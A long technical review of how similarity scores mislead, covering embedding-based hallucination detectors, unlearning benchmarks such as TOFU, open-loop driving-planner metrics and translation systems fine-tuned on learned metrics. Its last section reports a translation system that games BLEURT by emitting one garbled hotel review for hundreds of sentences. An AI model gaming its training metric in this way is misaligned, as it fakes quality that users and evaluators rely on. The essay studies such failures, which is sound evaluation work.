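*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested three related detection scores and found that more severe errors changed the scores more. Two of the scores separated true from false answers fairly well for history questions, but only one responded to counting errors. The scores also varied by subject, so a cut-off calibrated on history questions might not catch 95 per cent of errors in other subjects.

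Sinha's practical conclusion therefore holds only in a narrower form. Closeness to a source cannot catch nearly all false answers without also flagging too many correct ones, and tests on swapped answers greatly exaggerate how well it works. The stronger claim, that embeddings cannot distinguish modern hallucinations from faithful answers at all, does not hold, because Marín's figures of 69 to 78 per cent are well above chance. However, those figures come from one person's guesses and a comparison with the question instead of a document.

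### Do better-written errors score higher?

Similarity scores are likely to miss more errors as models write better. A clumsy false answer may also differ from the document in subject, vocabulary and style, and each difference lowers its score. A well-written answer with one wrong date will match the document in everything else, much like the near-copies that Adeola's encoder scored above faithful rewrites.

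Sinha goes further and blames training on human preferences, which rewards answers that sound confident and plausible. This is an inference, because Sinha did not compare the same model before and after such training. The older GPT-3 produced errors that were easier to detect than those in RAGTruth, but the tasks were different and the GPT-3 figure rests on very few faithful answers. Alansari and Luqman also write that fluent modern errors are harder to detect than the nonsense early language models often produced, but this is a general observation and does not come from a test of similarity scores.

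Marín's data only partly support the idea. The language model's false answers were closer to the correct answers than the human guesses were, with average cosines of 0.86 to 0.96 against 0.72 to 0.92. Yet three of the four encoders detected the model's errors slightly more often than the human ones. A direct test would give several generations of models the same documents and questions, match their true and false answers for length, and compare the AUCs.

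### Checking one claim at a time

An alternative is to split the answer into separate claims and use an entailment model or a language-model judge to test whether the relevant passage of the document supports each one. A wrong date is then checked separately instead of being a small part of one embedding.

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) splits biomedical answers into single pieces of information and averages their accuracy. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an answer with nine correct claims and one dangerous error would score 0.9. A safety filter should flag an answer if any claim fails. This rule makes false positives more common in long answers. If the checker wrongly rejects 2 per cent of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18 per cent of faithful answers with ten claims (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

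The splitting step can fail too. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) reports that RAGAS, a popular tool of this type, sometimes extracted no statements even from fairly long answers and so gave no score. The study had already excluded answers of fewer than three tokens because these are hard to turn into statements.

Indirect evidence suggests that finer checks work better. Marín cites an AUC of 0.87 for AlignScore, which compares each sentence of an answer with sections of the source. Janiak and colleagues tested SummaC, which applies an entailment model sentence by sentence. It agreed with a language-model judge somewhat better than BERTScore did, with AUCs of 0.78 for both models against 0.77 and 0.73. But plain ROUGE did better than SummaC and BERTScore, at 0.88 and 0.83, probably because the references were short and a correct answer often had to contain the same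 name as the reference.

None of these tests measured how many faithful answers the detector flags when it is set to catch 95 per cent of errors. The number could be high even with an AUC of 0.87, since the entailment score in Sinha's revision had an AUC of 0.81 and reportedly flagged every faithful answer. That score averaged 0.93 for faithful answers and 0.42 for false ones, but some false answers scored almost 1. A claim-by-claim checker that uses the same entailment model could make the same mistakes on individual claims.

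## Measuring forgotten knowledge by overlap with the old answer

In tests of unlearning, closeness to the reference is a bad sign, whereas for a hallucination detector it is a good one. Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book, while keeping its other abilities. Privacy law may require a developer to delete someone's data, and retraining a large model from scratch after every request would cost too much.

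The forget set contains the training examples that the model should forget, and the retain set contains the rest. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. To see how such a model would behave, researchers train another model, called the retain model, on the retain set alone.

The simplest way to test an unlearned model is to ask it questions about the forget set and compare its answers with the old ones. If the overlap is low, the model counts as having forgotten. TOFU, a widely used benchmark from 2024, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. An ordinary model knows nothing about these authors until researchers fine-tune it on all 4,000 pairs. They then try to make it forget some of the pairs, often a tenth. One of TOFU's measures is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the old answer's words that the new answer repeats in the same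 order.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose the old answer was "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul, South Korea", which has eight words if the hyphenated name counts as one. Here are three invented answers that a model might give after unlearning:

| Answer | ROUGE-L recall | Does the model still know the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Ji-Yeon Park was born in Oslo, Norway | 5/8 = 0.63 | Apparently not |
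| Her birthplace is Seoul | 1/8 = 0.13 | Yes |
| I don't know | 0/8 = 0 | Impossible to tell |

With a cut-off of 0.5, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model that guesses Oslo remembers the fact and the model that names Seoul has forgotten it. The first error comes from stock wording. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) warn in *OpenUnlearning* that TOFU's answers are long and descriptive, so ROUGE recall may partly measure whether a model has learned their template.

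The opposite error is more serious for privacy, because the developer may release a model that still holds the data. Some unlearning methods train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This brings ROUGE close to zero whether or not the weights still encode the fact. Small changes to the question can also bring knowledge back. Dorna and colleagues cite an earlier finding that paraphrasing could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

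### Testing the measures on models with known histories

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures of remaining knowledge, including ROUGE, on versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 whose training history they controlled. Thirty of these models had learned the facts in a forget set of 400 TOFU questions, and 30 had not.

The training data varied between models to make the task harder. Of the 30 models taught the facts, some trained on the original answers, some on paraphrases, and some on biographies written from the answers. The other 30 trained on the retain set, either alone, with wrong answers to the forget questions, or with biographies of real celebrities. A measure that only detects the format of the training data would therefore do badly.

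They called a measure faithful if it separated the two groups:

faithfulness = AUC of the scores of the 30 models with the knowledge against those of the 30 without it

The groups contain no unlearned models, so a good AUC does not show that a measure can detect knowledge that unlearning has merely suppressed. That was tested separately, with two stress tests on about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods.

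The first is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, here 4 bits each, to make it cheaper to run. This teaches the model nothing about the forget set. But unlearning may have changed the weights so slightly that rounding undoes the change, and then the "forgotten" answers return. The second is relearning, in which the unlearned model and the retain model both train briefly on the forget set. The retain model will learn something from this too. If the unlearned model's score rises much faster, it probably still held knowledge that the measure had missed. With scores arranged so that higher means more knowledge, the formulas are

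quantisation robustness = min(score before / score after, 1)

relearning robustness = min(retain model's rise / unlearned model's rise, 1)

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives the quantisation formula in this form. The original paper seems to swap the "before" and "after" labels, which would penalise a falling score instead of a rising one.

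For each measure, Dorna and colleagues excluded unlearned models that had lost more than 20 per cent of their general ability or still counted as knowledgeable by that measure. This left the models that a developer relying on the measure might release. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is itself the harmonic mean of the two stress-test results, so one poor result pulls the overall score down sharply.

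| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE against a paraphrased answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

ROUGE came eighth of the 12 overall. There are 900 ways to pair a model that has the knowledge with one that doesn't. ROUGE's faithfulness of 0.79 means that it puts about 190 of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 70 for extraction strength.

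The quantisation result of 0.93 is good. A model would get this result if, for example, its ROUGE score rose from 0.40 to 0.43 after compression. The relearning result of 0.48 is the weak point. It means that the retain model's score rises about half as much as the unlearned model's, for instance by 0.12 against 0.25. Many models that seemed to have forgotten the old answers were therefore much quicker to produce them again than a model that had never seen them. Extraction strength has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a result of 0.68.

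Robustness is of little use without faithfulness. Dorna and colleagues point out that a measure that gave every model the same score would pass the quantisation test perfectly but provide no information. Of all 12 measures, the probability of a paraphrased answer has the best relearning result and the worst faithfulness.

### Why extraction strength does better

Extraction strength also compares the model's output with the old wording, but it does so more strictly. The evaluator gives the model the question and the first k tokens of the old answer, and looks for the smallest k after which the model completes the rest exactly. For an answer of T tokens,

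extraction strength = 1 − k/T

A model that has forgotten where Ji-Yeon Park was born might need to be given the answer up to and including "Seoul" before it could add "South Korea". If we count words instead of tokens, k is then 6 and extraction strength is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25, whereas the guess of Oslo had a ROUGE score of 0.63. Extraction strength gives no credit for the stock wording before the fact. Starting the answer for the model also steers it towards the old phrasing, so the metric is less likely to miss the knowledge of a model that would otherwise have said "Her birthplace is Seoul".

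Extraction strength depends on where the fact appears in the sentence. In "Seoul is the city where the author was born", a model given "Seoul" could complete the rest from general knowledge of such sentences, so extraction strength could be high even if the model had forgotten the fact.

Comparing answers with a paraphrase raised ROUGE's faithfulness from 0.79 to 0.89, perhaps because a paraphrase shares less of the stock wording. Using a paraphrase did not help with relearning, however. Starting the model's answer with an agreeable phrase to get past refusals raised faithfulness only to 0.83.

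### Forgetting too much

The lowest possible overlap is not necessarily the best result, even though low overlap counts as success. Dorna and colleagues show this in a comparison of eight unlearning methods, which they scored on forgetting, privacy and utility, with higher scores being better. The forgetting score combines four measures, none of which is ROUGE: extraction strength, exact memorisation (the share of the old answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly), and two based on the probability of a paraphrased answer. A higher value on any of these lowers the forgetting score.

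| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The retain model has never seen the forget set, but its forgetting score is only 0.31 because it can still predict common words, copy the author's name from the question and guess some yes-or-no answers. GradDiff's score of 0.97 therefore means that it avoids answers a model without the knowledge could plausibly give, not that it has forgotten more thoroughly.

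This avoidance is itself a privacy leak. The privacy score uses membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. Lee and colleagues score each attack as

privacy = 1 − min(|AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retain model| / AUC of the retain model, 1)

Suppose the attack has an AUC of 0.5 on the retain model. If the unlearned model assigns every forgotten text a lower probability than any comparable new text, the AUC and the privacy score are both 0. An attacker who knows this can reverse the attack and identify the forgotten texts by their low probability.

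GradDiff's training objective has no natural stopping point. It minimises

−γ × loss on the forget set + α × loss on the retain set

where γ and α are weights. The first term keeps falling as the model gets worse at the old answers, even after it has become worse than the retain model.

Dorna and colleagues made this more likely by choosing the settings for each method that gave the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because a developer would not normally have a retain model to compare with. When they also ranked the methods without privacy, GradDiff came first with 0.87. By the same formula the retain model, which is the ideal result, would get 0.47 and rank behind six of the eight methods, so the ranking is measuring the wrong thing. (The paper lists 0.58 for the retain model, which appears to be its score with privacy included.)

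GradDiff did much better, with a privacy score of 0.79, when Lee and colleagues considered privacy in choosing its settings. They also searched a somewhat different range of settings, so the selection rule isn't the only reason for the improvement. But selecting for the highest forgetting score evidently encourages this kind of damage.

Low word overlap can also make unlearning look successful when it has ruined the model. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten unlearning methods on models that take images as well as text. The crudest, gradient ascent, only raises the loss on the forget set. It reduced ROUGE-L on the forget set to 0.003, compared with 0.207 for the retain model. But it also reduced ROUGE-L to 0.003 or less on material the model was supposed to keep, and the model scored zero on six of seven general benchmarks. Gradient ascent still had the second-highest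 forgetting score of the ten methods, and the highest score for resisting attempts to recover the knowledge, because the model could hardly answer anything.

An evaluator should therefore judge a forgetting score by its distance from the retain model's value. SimNPO scored 0.32, almost exactly the retain model's 0.31, and had the best privacy score of the eight methods. But matching one score is not enough, because a model could reach 0.31 by forgetting some facts too thoroughly and others not at all.

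### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

Lee and colleagues try to avoid the problem of wording with their Unlearning Depth Score. It uses activation patching, which copies one model's internal activations into another as both process the same text. The method involves three models: the full model (which learned everything), the retain model and the unlearned model. The procedure for each question is as follows.

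1. Feed the question and its correct answer to the full model, and record the log-probability it gives to the tokens that state the fact, such as "Seoul, South Korea".
2. At one layer, replace the activations used to predict those tokens with the retain model's. The retain model lacks the fact, so the log-probability falls. Call the average fall per token Δ₁.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations, and call the fall Δ₂.
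4. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.

If unlearning removed the fact, the unlearned model's activations should be as unhelpful as the retain model's, and Δ₂ should be close to Δ₁. If the fact is still there, the full model can read it from the copied activations, and Δ₂ stays near zero. The score adds up the results:

score = sum of Δ₂ over the layers / sum of Δ₁ over the layers

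Before the values are added, any Δ₂ below 0 is raised to 0 and any Δ₂ above Δ₁ is lowered to Δ₁. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retain model. The final score is the average over all questions.

In one example, the unlearning method had trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answer, that an author writes historical fiction. At layer 13, the retain model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.30, but the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.30. The score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable. The logit lens, an alternative that converts each layer's activations directly into word predictions, gave 0.80 for the same example. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can shift activations so that this conversion fails, even though later layers can still use them.

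A related method trains the model to answer "I don't know". One model unlearned this way had an average overlap score of 0.08. The score reached 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but stayed below 0.05 for names, book titles, biographical details and descriptions. If the model had learned to say "I don't know" consistently, the score would be low for every type of question.

Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures on 150 unlearned models, using the same benchmark and base model as Dorna and colleagues. Their own measure ranked first, scoring 0.97 on faithfulness, 0.97 on quantisation and 0.90 on relearning. The logit lens ranked second and extraction strength third. ROUGE ranked 17th, and ROUGE against a paraphrased answer ranked 19th.

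The measure's first place should be treated with caution, since inventors rarely design a test that their own measure fails. It also has a large advantage over ROUGE because it uses a retain model and activations. These don't guarantee success, since centred kernel alignment, which also compares activations with the retain model's, came last. Lee and colleagues also found that their score ranks the 150 models almost the same way without a retain model (a rank correlation of 0.994), although it then lacks a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Because the score cannot exceed 1, it does not distinguish perfect unlearning from excessive unlearning. Developers would still need to check the model's utility and privacy.

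### A study that ranks word overlap highest

Chen and colleagues used the same general design to test 13 measures on a version of LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They found nearly the opposite. BLEU came first with an overall score of 0.95, and ROUGE-L second with 0.92.

| Study | Type of model | ROUGE faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Rank of ROUGE |
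|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues | Text | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 8th of 12 |
| Lee and colleagues | Text | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 17th of 20 |
| Chen and colleagues | Images and text | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2nd of 13 |

The ranks are not directly comparable because the studies tested different lists of measures. Chen and colleagues did not include extraction strength or any measure based on patching, so their result does not show that word overlap is better than either. By faithfulness alone, BLEU would rank fourth in their study and ROUGE-L fifth. Both rank high because of the robustness tests, and most of the disagreement between the studies is about relearning.

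The robustness formulas differ too. Lee and colleagues object that the original ones penalise only rising scores. Quantisation can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE for reasons unrelated to knowledge. If ROUGE falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the original formula still gives a perfect 1. They replace it with a symmetric version:

quantisation robustness = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

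This gives 0.67 for the same fall. They change the relearning formula in the same way, replacing the scores before and after with the rises of the unlearned and retain models.

The new symmetric formula does not explain why ROUGE's relearning result fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Lee and colleagues attribute the low result to unlearned models recovering much faster than the retain model, but the new formula gives higher scores than the original in such cases. If the retain model rises by 0.12 and the unlearned model by 0.25, it gives 0.65 instead of 0.48. The difference must therefore come mainly from the models or from how the two studies computed the scores. Each study selected its own unlearned models, and the filters left a different subset for each measure.

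Chen and colleagues use the original type of formula but reverse the scores so that higher means more forgetting. Suppose quantisation doubles a knowledge score from 0.10 to 0.20. Dorna and colleagues' formula gives 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. If the forgetting score is 1 minus the knowledge score, it falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. Their version therefore penalises such increases much less when a measure's knowledge scores are low, as ROUGE-L's were throughout their study.

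In one comparison of unlearning methods, the fine-tuned model had a ROUGE-L of 0.242 on the forget set before any unlearning, and the retain model had 0.207. Even if quantisation raised a model's ROUGE-L from 0.207 to 0.242, the robustness score would be (1 − 0.242)/(1 − 0.207), or 0.96, so the test could hardly produce a bad result for ROUGE-L in that range.

Reversing the scores does not change the relearning result, because the formula uses only the sizes of the changes. The high result of 0.96 may instead reflect how little there was to recover. The fine-tuned model answered 39 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the forget set correctly, compared with 37 per cent for the retain model. On sentence completion, they scored 14 and 13 per cent. If training on the facts barely improved the answers, unlearned models would have little hidden knowledge to speed up relearning. The models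 in the metric test may have learned more than this fine-tuned model, since ROUGE-L separated them with an AUC of 0.87. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even if the gap between them is small.

The three studies show that word overlap carries some information about whether a model learned a set of facts, but they do not support a general ranking of measures. Two of them share a benchmark and a small base model, so their finding that ROUGE is weak may not hold for larger models or real data. The third used a setting in which ROUGE was unlikely to fail the robustness tests. Even its better AUC of 0.87 means that about one pair in eight is in the wrong order, which is too many for a developer who has to confirm that a particular person's data is gone.

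## Grading driving plans by distance from a human driver's path

Similarity scores can also mislead when no language is involved. A self-driving car's planner decides where the car should go, usually as a series of points (waypoints) for the next few seconds. Developers often compare these points with the path a human driver took in the same situation, and a smaller distance counts as better driving.

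The usual distance is the L2 error. If a waypoint is at (x, y) and the human driver was at (a, b) at that moment, then

L2 error = the average, over all waypoints, of √((x − a)² + (y − b)²)

A second measure, the collision rate, places a box the size of the car at each waypoint and checks whether it overlaps a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

This kind of test is called open-loop evaluation. After each plan, the planner receives the next recorded moment, with the car where the human driver had taken it, so the plan never affects the car's position. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator moves the car according to the plan and gives the planner the view from the car's new position. Only a closed-loop test can show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes.

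### A planner without cameras

In 2023 the most common open-loop test used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 short drives. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues at Baidu (2023) trained a small network on this dataset without any camera or lidar (laser scanner) data. The network received 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four past moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The table compares this network with three systems that process camera images. Each figure is the average of the results for one, two and three seconds ahead.

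| Planner | Cameras | L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| VAD-Tiny | Yes | 0.41 m | 0.16% |
| VAD-Base | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Small network, past path only | No | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| The same plus acceleration | No | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| The same plus velocity | No | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| The same plus the command | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

The full network's L2 error was about 20 per cent lower than that of VAD-Base, the best camera-based system. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference was only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also crude. It drew obstacles on a grid of half-metre cells and counted about 2 per cent of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

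The command revealed part of the human driver's path, because it was "turn left" whenever the driver moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. But VAD-Base also received the command, and the small network had a slightly lower L2 error even without it. Zhai and colleagues call their network "an impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

### Why the blind planner scored well

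Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data is simple straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. A rule that did only this had an L2 error of 0.83 metres. UniAD and VAD-Base did worse, at 1.03 and 1.25 metres, when given camera images but no information about the car's own motion.

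Li and colleagues altered the inputs of VAD-Base, a planner with both kinds of input, to see what it relied on. They also measured how often a planned path hits the edge of the road. Their collision rates come from a finer grid, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Change to the input | L2 error | Collision rate | Road-edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Snow added to the images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
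| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD-Base could no longer detect objects, but its L2 error rose by only 9 centimetres. Its error was still lower than that of a version with working cameras whose planning module did not receive the car's speed (0.72 metres). Giving VAD-Base a wrong speed, however, ruined its plan.

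The road-edge measure changed the ranking. Li and colleagues' camera-free network had a lower L2 error than UniAD with full information about the car's motion (0.35 against 0.46 metres), but it hit the road edge almost twice as often (2.93 against 1.59 per cent). The new measure also has a loophole, as the last row of the table shows. When VAD-Base received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still and got its best road-edge result.

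Li and colleagues also found a case in which optimising for one measure made another much worse. UniAD has an optional final step that shifts the planned path away from predicted obstacles. This step reduced the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised the road-edge rate from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent.

### One pedestrian in a hundred clips

Suppose a planner always continues straight ahead at its current speed, here 10 metres per second. Nothing unusual happens in 99 of 100 clips, and in those its plan is on average 0.30 metres from the human path. In the remaining clip, a pedestrian steps out, and the human driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops after 10 metres.

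| Seconds ahead | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned position (m) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Human driver's position (m) | 4.4 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Distance (m) | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The L2 error for this clip is 9.0 metres, but the average over all 100 clips is only (99 × 0.30 + 9.0)/100 = 0.387 metres. A second planner brakes exactly as the human driver did in this clip but is 0.40 metres off in the other 99, so its average is 0.396 metres, slightly worse than that of the planner that runs over the pedestrian.

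Even the collision rate can miss this. At 10 metres per second, a car moves 5 metres between waypoints half a second apart. A typical car is 4 or 5 metres long, so a pedestrian can stand in the gap between the car's boxes at consecutive waypoints.

Averaging can also hide improvements. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent on turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight roads. Turns made up only 13 per cent of the test scenes, so the overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent.

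### From recorded paths to simulation

These results describe the planners and tests of 2023, and researchers have since changed the tests. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that moves a simulated car along the plan for four seconds and scores the outcome instead of the distance from the human path:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

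Each term lies between 0 and 1, and hitting another road user or leaving the road makes the whole score zero. The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. Before this filtering, a planner that kept its speed and direction scored 79 per cent, against 91 for the human drivers. Afterwards it scored 22 per cent and the humans 95. A network that knew only the car's motion and the navigation command scored 65.6, while every planner with sensors scored above 83. (Running such an input-blind baseline is a useful check on other scores too.)

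In the original NAVSIM, the planner still plans only once per scene, and the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore classes this version as open-loop evaluation with better metrics. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, with 220 routes in a simulator built on a game engine. Newer simulators such as HUGSIM and AlpaSim reconstruct real streets from recorded drives and generate camera images for wherever the plan takes the car.

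### Does open-loop rank predict closed-loop rank?

L2 error predicts driving performance poorly when the planners differ in design. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners and found no significant rank correlation between L2 error and the driving score on Bench2Drive. If lower error always meant a higher score, the correlation would be −1. The paper reports −0.36, but the figures it lists yield −0.14.

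NAVSIM scores did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight planners and 25 of the 28 pairs in the right order. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight on NAVSIM and came third overall there, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises more heavily. Eight planners are a small sample, and they differ in sensors and training data.

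A planner can score high on NAVSIM and still fail many turns in closed-loop simulation. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading planners on 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators. Four of them scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, and their plans succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of its turns. In closed loop, the same four passed only 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, depending on the planner and the simulator, even though the passing rule was more lenient.

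Gao and colleagues explain that NAVSIM tests planners only at or near positions that the human driver reached. In closed loop, small errors in the car's heading can grow inside a junction. When they corrected each plan by the car's heading error, 36 of 71 failed turns succeeded, compared with only three when corrections of the same size were made in random directions. The median correction was less than 2 degrees. An error of 2 degrees shifts a point 10 metres ahead by only 35 centimetres, so it hardly affects a distance score.

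Distance scores also don't measure whether a car can follow the plan smoothly. A plan that stays 20 centimetres to the left of the human path has the same L2 error as one that alternates between 20 centimetres left and right of it, although the second would make the car swerve every half second. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, smoothed the middle of each plan and kept its endpoint fixed. This changed the average distance from the human path by about 3 centimetres, but raised UniAD's closed-loop score on HUGSIM from 27.8 to 37.3 and that of another planner, VaVAM, from 23.1 to 39.6. UniAD's score rose even though its plans moved slightly farther from the human path.

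In the same simulator, VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median distance of 1.2 metres) than in completed drives (2.0 metres). This is weaker evidence, since the completed drives may have had more time to drift from the recorded path.

### Comparing versions of one planner

Researchers now often report both L2 error and closed-loop results. In *BEVLM*, Monninger, Xie and colleagues (2026) used language models to help train the part of a planner that interprets camera images. They measured L2 error on nuScenes, then ran the planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations. A planner gets the maximum score of 5 if it avoids a collision, and it loses fewer points for slower impacts.

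| Version of UniAD | L2 error | NeuroNCAP score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a small language model | 0.97 m | 2.93 | 54% |
| Trained with a larger language model | 1.00 m | 3.05 | 47% |
| Original | 1.05 m | 2.38 | 56% |
| Trained to match text embeddings | 1.07 m | 2.07 | 67% |
| Trained on the same text with a new decoder | 1.07 m | 2.02 | 70% |
| Trained with a random network in place of the language model | 1.16 m | 1.75 | 73% |

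L2 error predicts the order quite well here. Of the 15 pairs, 13 are in the same order on L2 error and NeuroNCAP score, one is tied on L2 error, and one is reversed. The reversed pair differs by only 0.12 points, which is within the chance variation between simulation runs. But L2 error is a poor guide to the size of the differences. The two versions at 1.07 metres were only 2 centimetres worse than the original, yet their collision rates were 11 and 14 percentage points higher.

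The shared design may explain the good ordering. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of planners, but not across families. Even within a family, the relationship has exceptions. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes several ways to adapt an open-source driver-assistance system. Longer training on recorded drives gave the lowest displacement error of its group but added the most at-fault failures in closed loop, although the change in the overall score was inconclusive.

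### The case for open-loop scores

Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, like similarity scores for text. Wang and colleagues report that a closed-loop evaluation can take hours per model, and that scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model. Li and colleagues add that open-loop tests use real sensor data and real traffic, which are hard to reproduce in simulation. Some newer tests avoid closed-loop simulation with little loss of accuracy. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its test, which uses a second round of planning from pre-generated images, correlates strongly with closed-loop scores.

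Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator. In tests by Gao and colleagues, one planner passed 68 per cent of turns in HUGSIM but 9 per cent in AlpaSim. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that implementation details dominate the comfort score in Bench2Drive.

Averaging is also a problem in closed-loop tests. HUGSIM's overall score mostly reflects how planners react to vehicles that its designers added to the scenes, so a failed turn lowers it only slightly. Two planners in *LaWanle* both scored 0.46 overall, although one passed 68 per cent of the turns and the other 51 per cent. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, recommends supporting claims with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts to the car.

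## Translation systems trained to maximise a similarity score

Most of the failures so far involved scores that nobody had trained a system to maximise. In machine translation, researchers can study the effect of such training by training the same system on different similarity scores. They can then use the other scores to check whether the translations improved or only the score used in training did.

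### Minimum risk training

A translation system normally learns from pairs of sentences, a source x and a human translation y, by raising the probability it gives to each word of y. Minimum risk training is a second stage that works on whole translations. The system generates several candidates for x, a program scores each one against y, and training shifts probability towards the candidates with high scores. Formally, it minimises

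risk = the sum, over all pairs (x, y) and all candidates c for x, of P(c | x) × Δ(c, y)

where P(c | x) is the probability that the system gives to the candidate, and Δ is a loss, for example 1 minus the similarity score.

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The expected score is 0.69, so the risk is 0.31. The push on each candidate is its probability times its score minus 0.69, which gives −0.045, +0.003 and +0.042. The third candidate gains the most, and the first loses. The score is the formula's only measure of quality, so if the 0.9 is a mistake, training reinforces it.

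### One hotel review for a thousand sentences

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare six metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, BARTScore and UniTE. BARTScore is based on the probability that a language model gives to a text. UniTE is a learned metric, like COMET, and works with or without the source sentence. They built ordinary systems for translating English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish, then fine-tuned each system on one metric at a time, with 12 candidate translations per sentence.

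Training the English-German system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15 per cent. Its BLEU score fell from 28.4 to zero, and its COMET score fell by 435 per cent, from positive to well below zero.

The system had stopped translating. It produced the same garbled hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The review praises the location twice and describes the staff as "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word meaning roughly "help-helpful". Another 386 sentences got a copy that differs by one capital letter, so these two outputs make up 36 per cent of the total. Measured by entropy, the system's output was about as varied as random draws from a list of 96 sentences (6.58 bits), while the human translations hardly repeated (11.55 bits).

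Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation because it scores well against any reference:

| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| a | 0.90 |
| 123 | 0.87 |
| May the sunshine always be with you. | 0.83 |

The score for this output hardly depends on the reference, so it no longer measures similarity. Better or additional references would not help. The system also no longer needs to use the source sentence, because the same output gets a high score every time. Word-overlap metrics have many faults, but they would give the review a score of zero against the reference "123".

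This looks like extremal Goodhart, since presumably few of the people whose ratings trained BLEURT ever saw text like this.

### Which metrics collapsed

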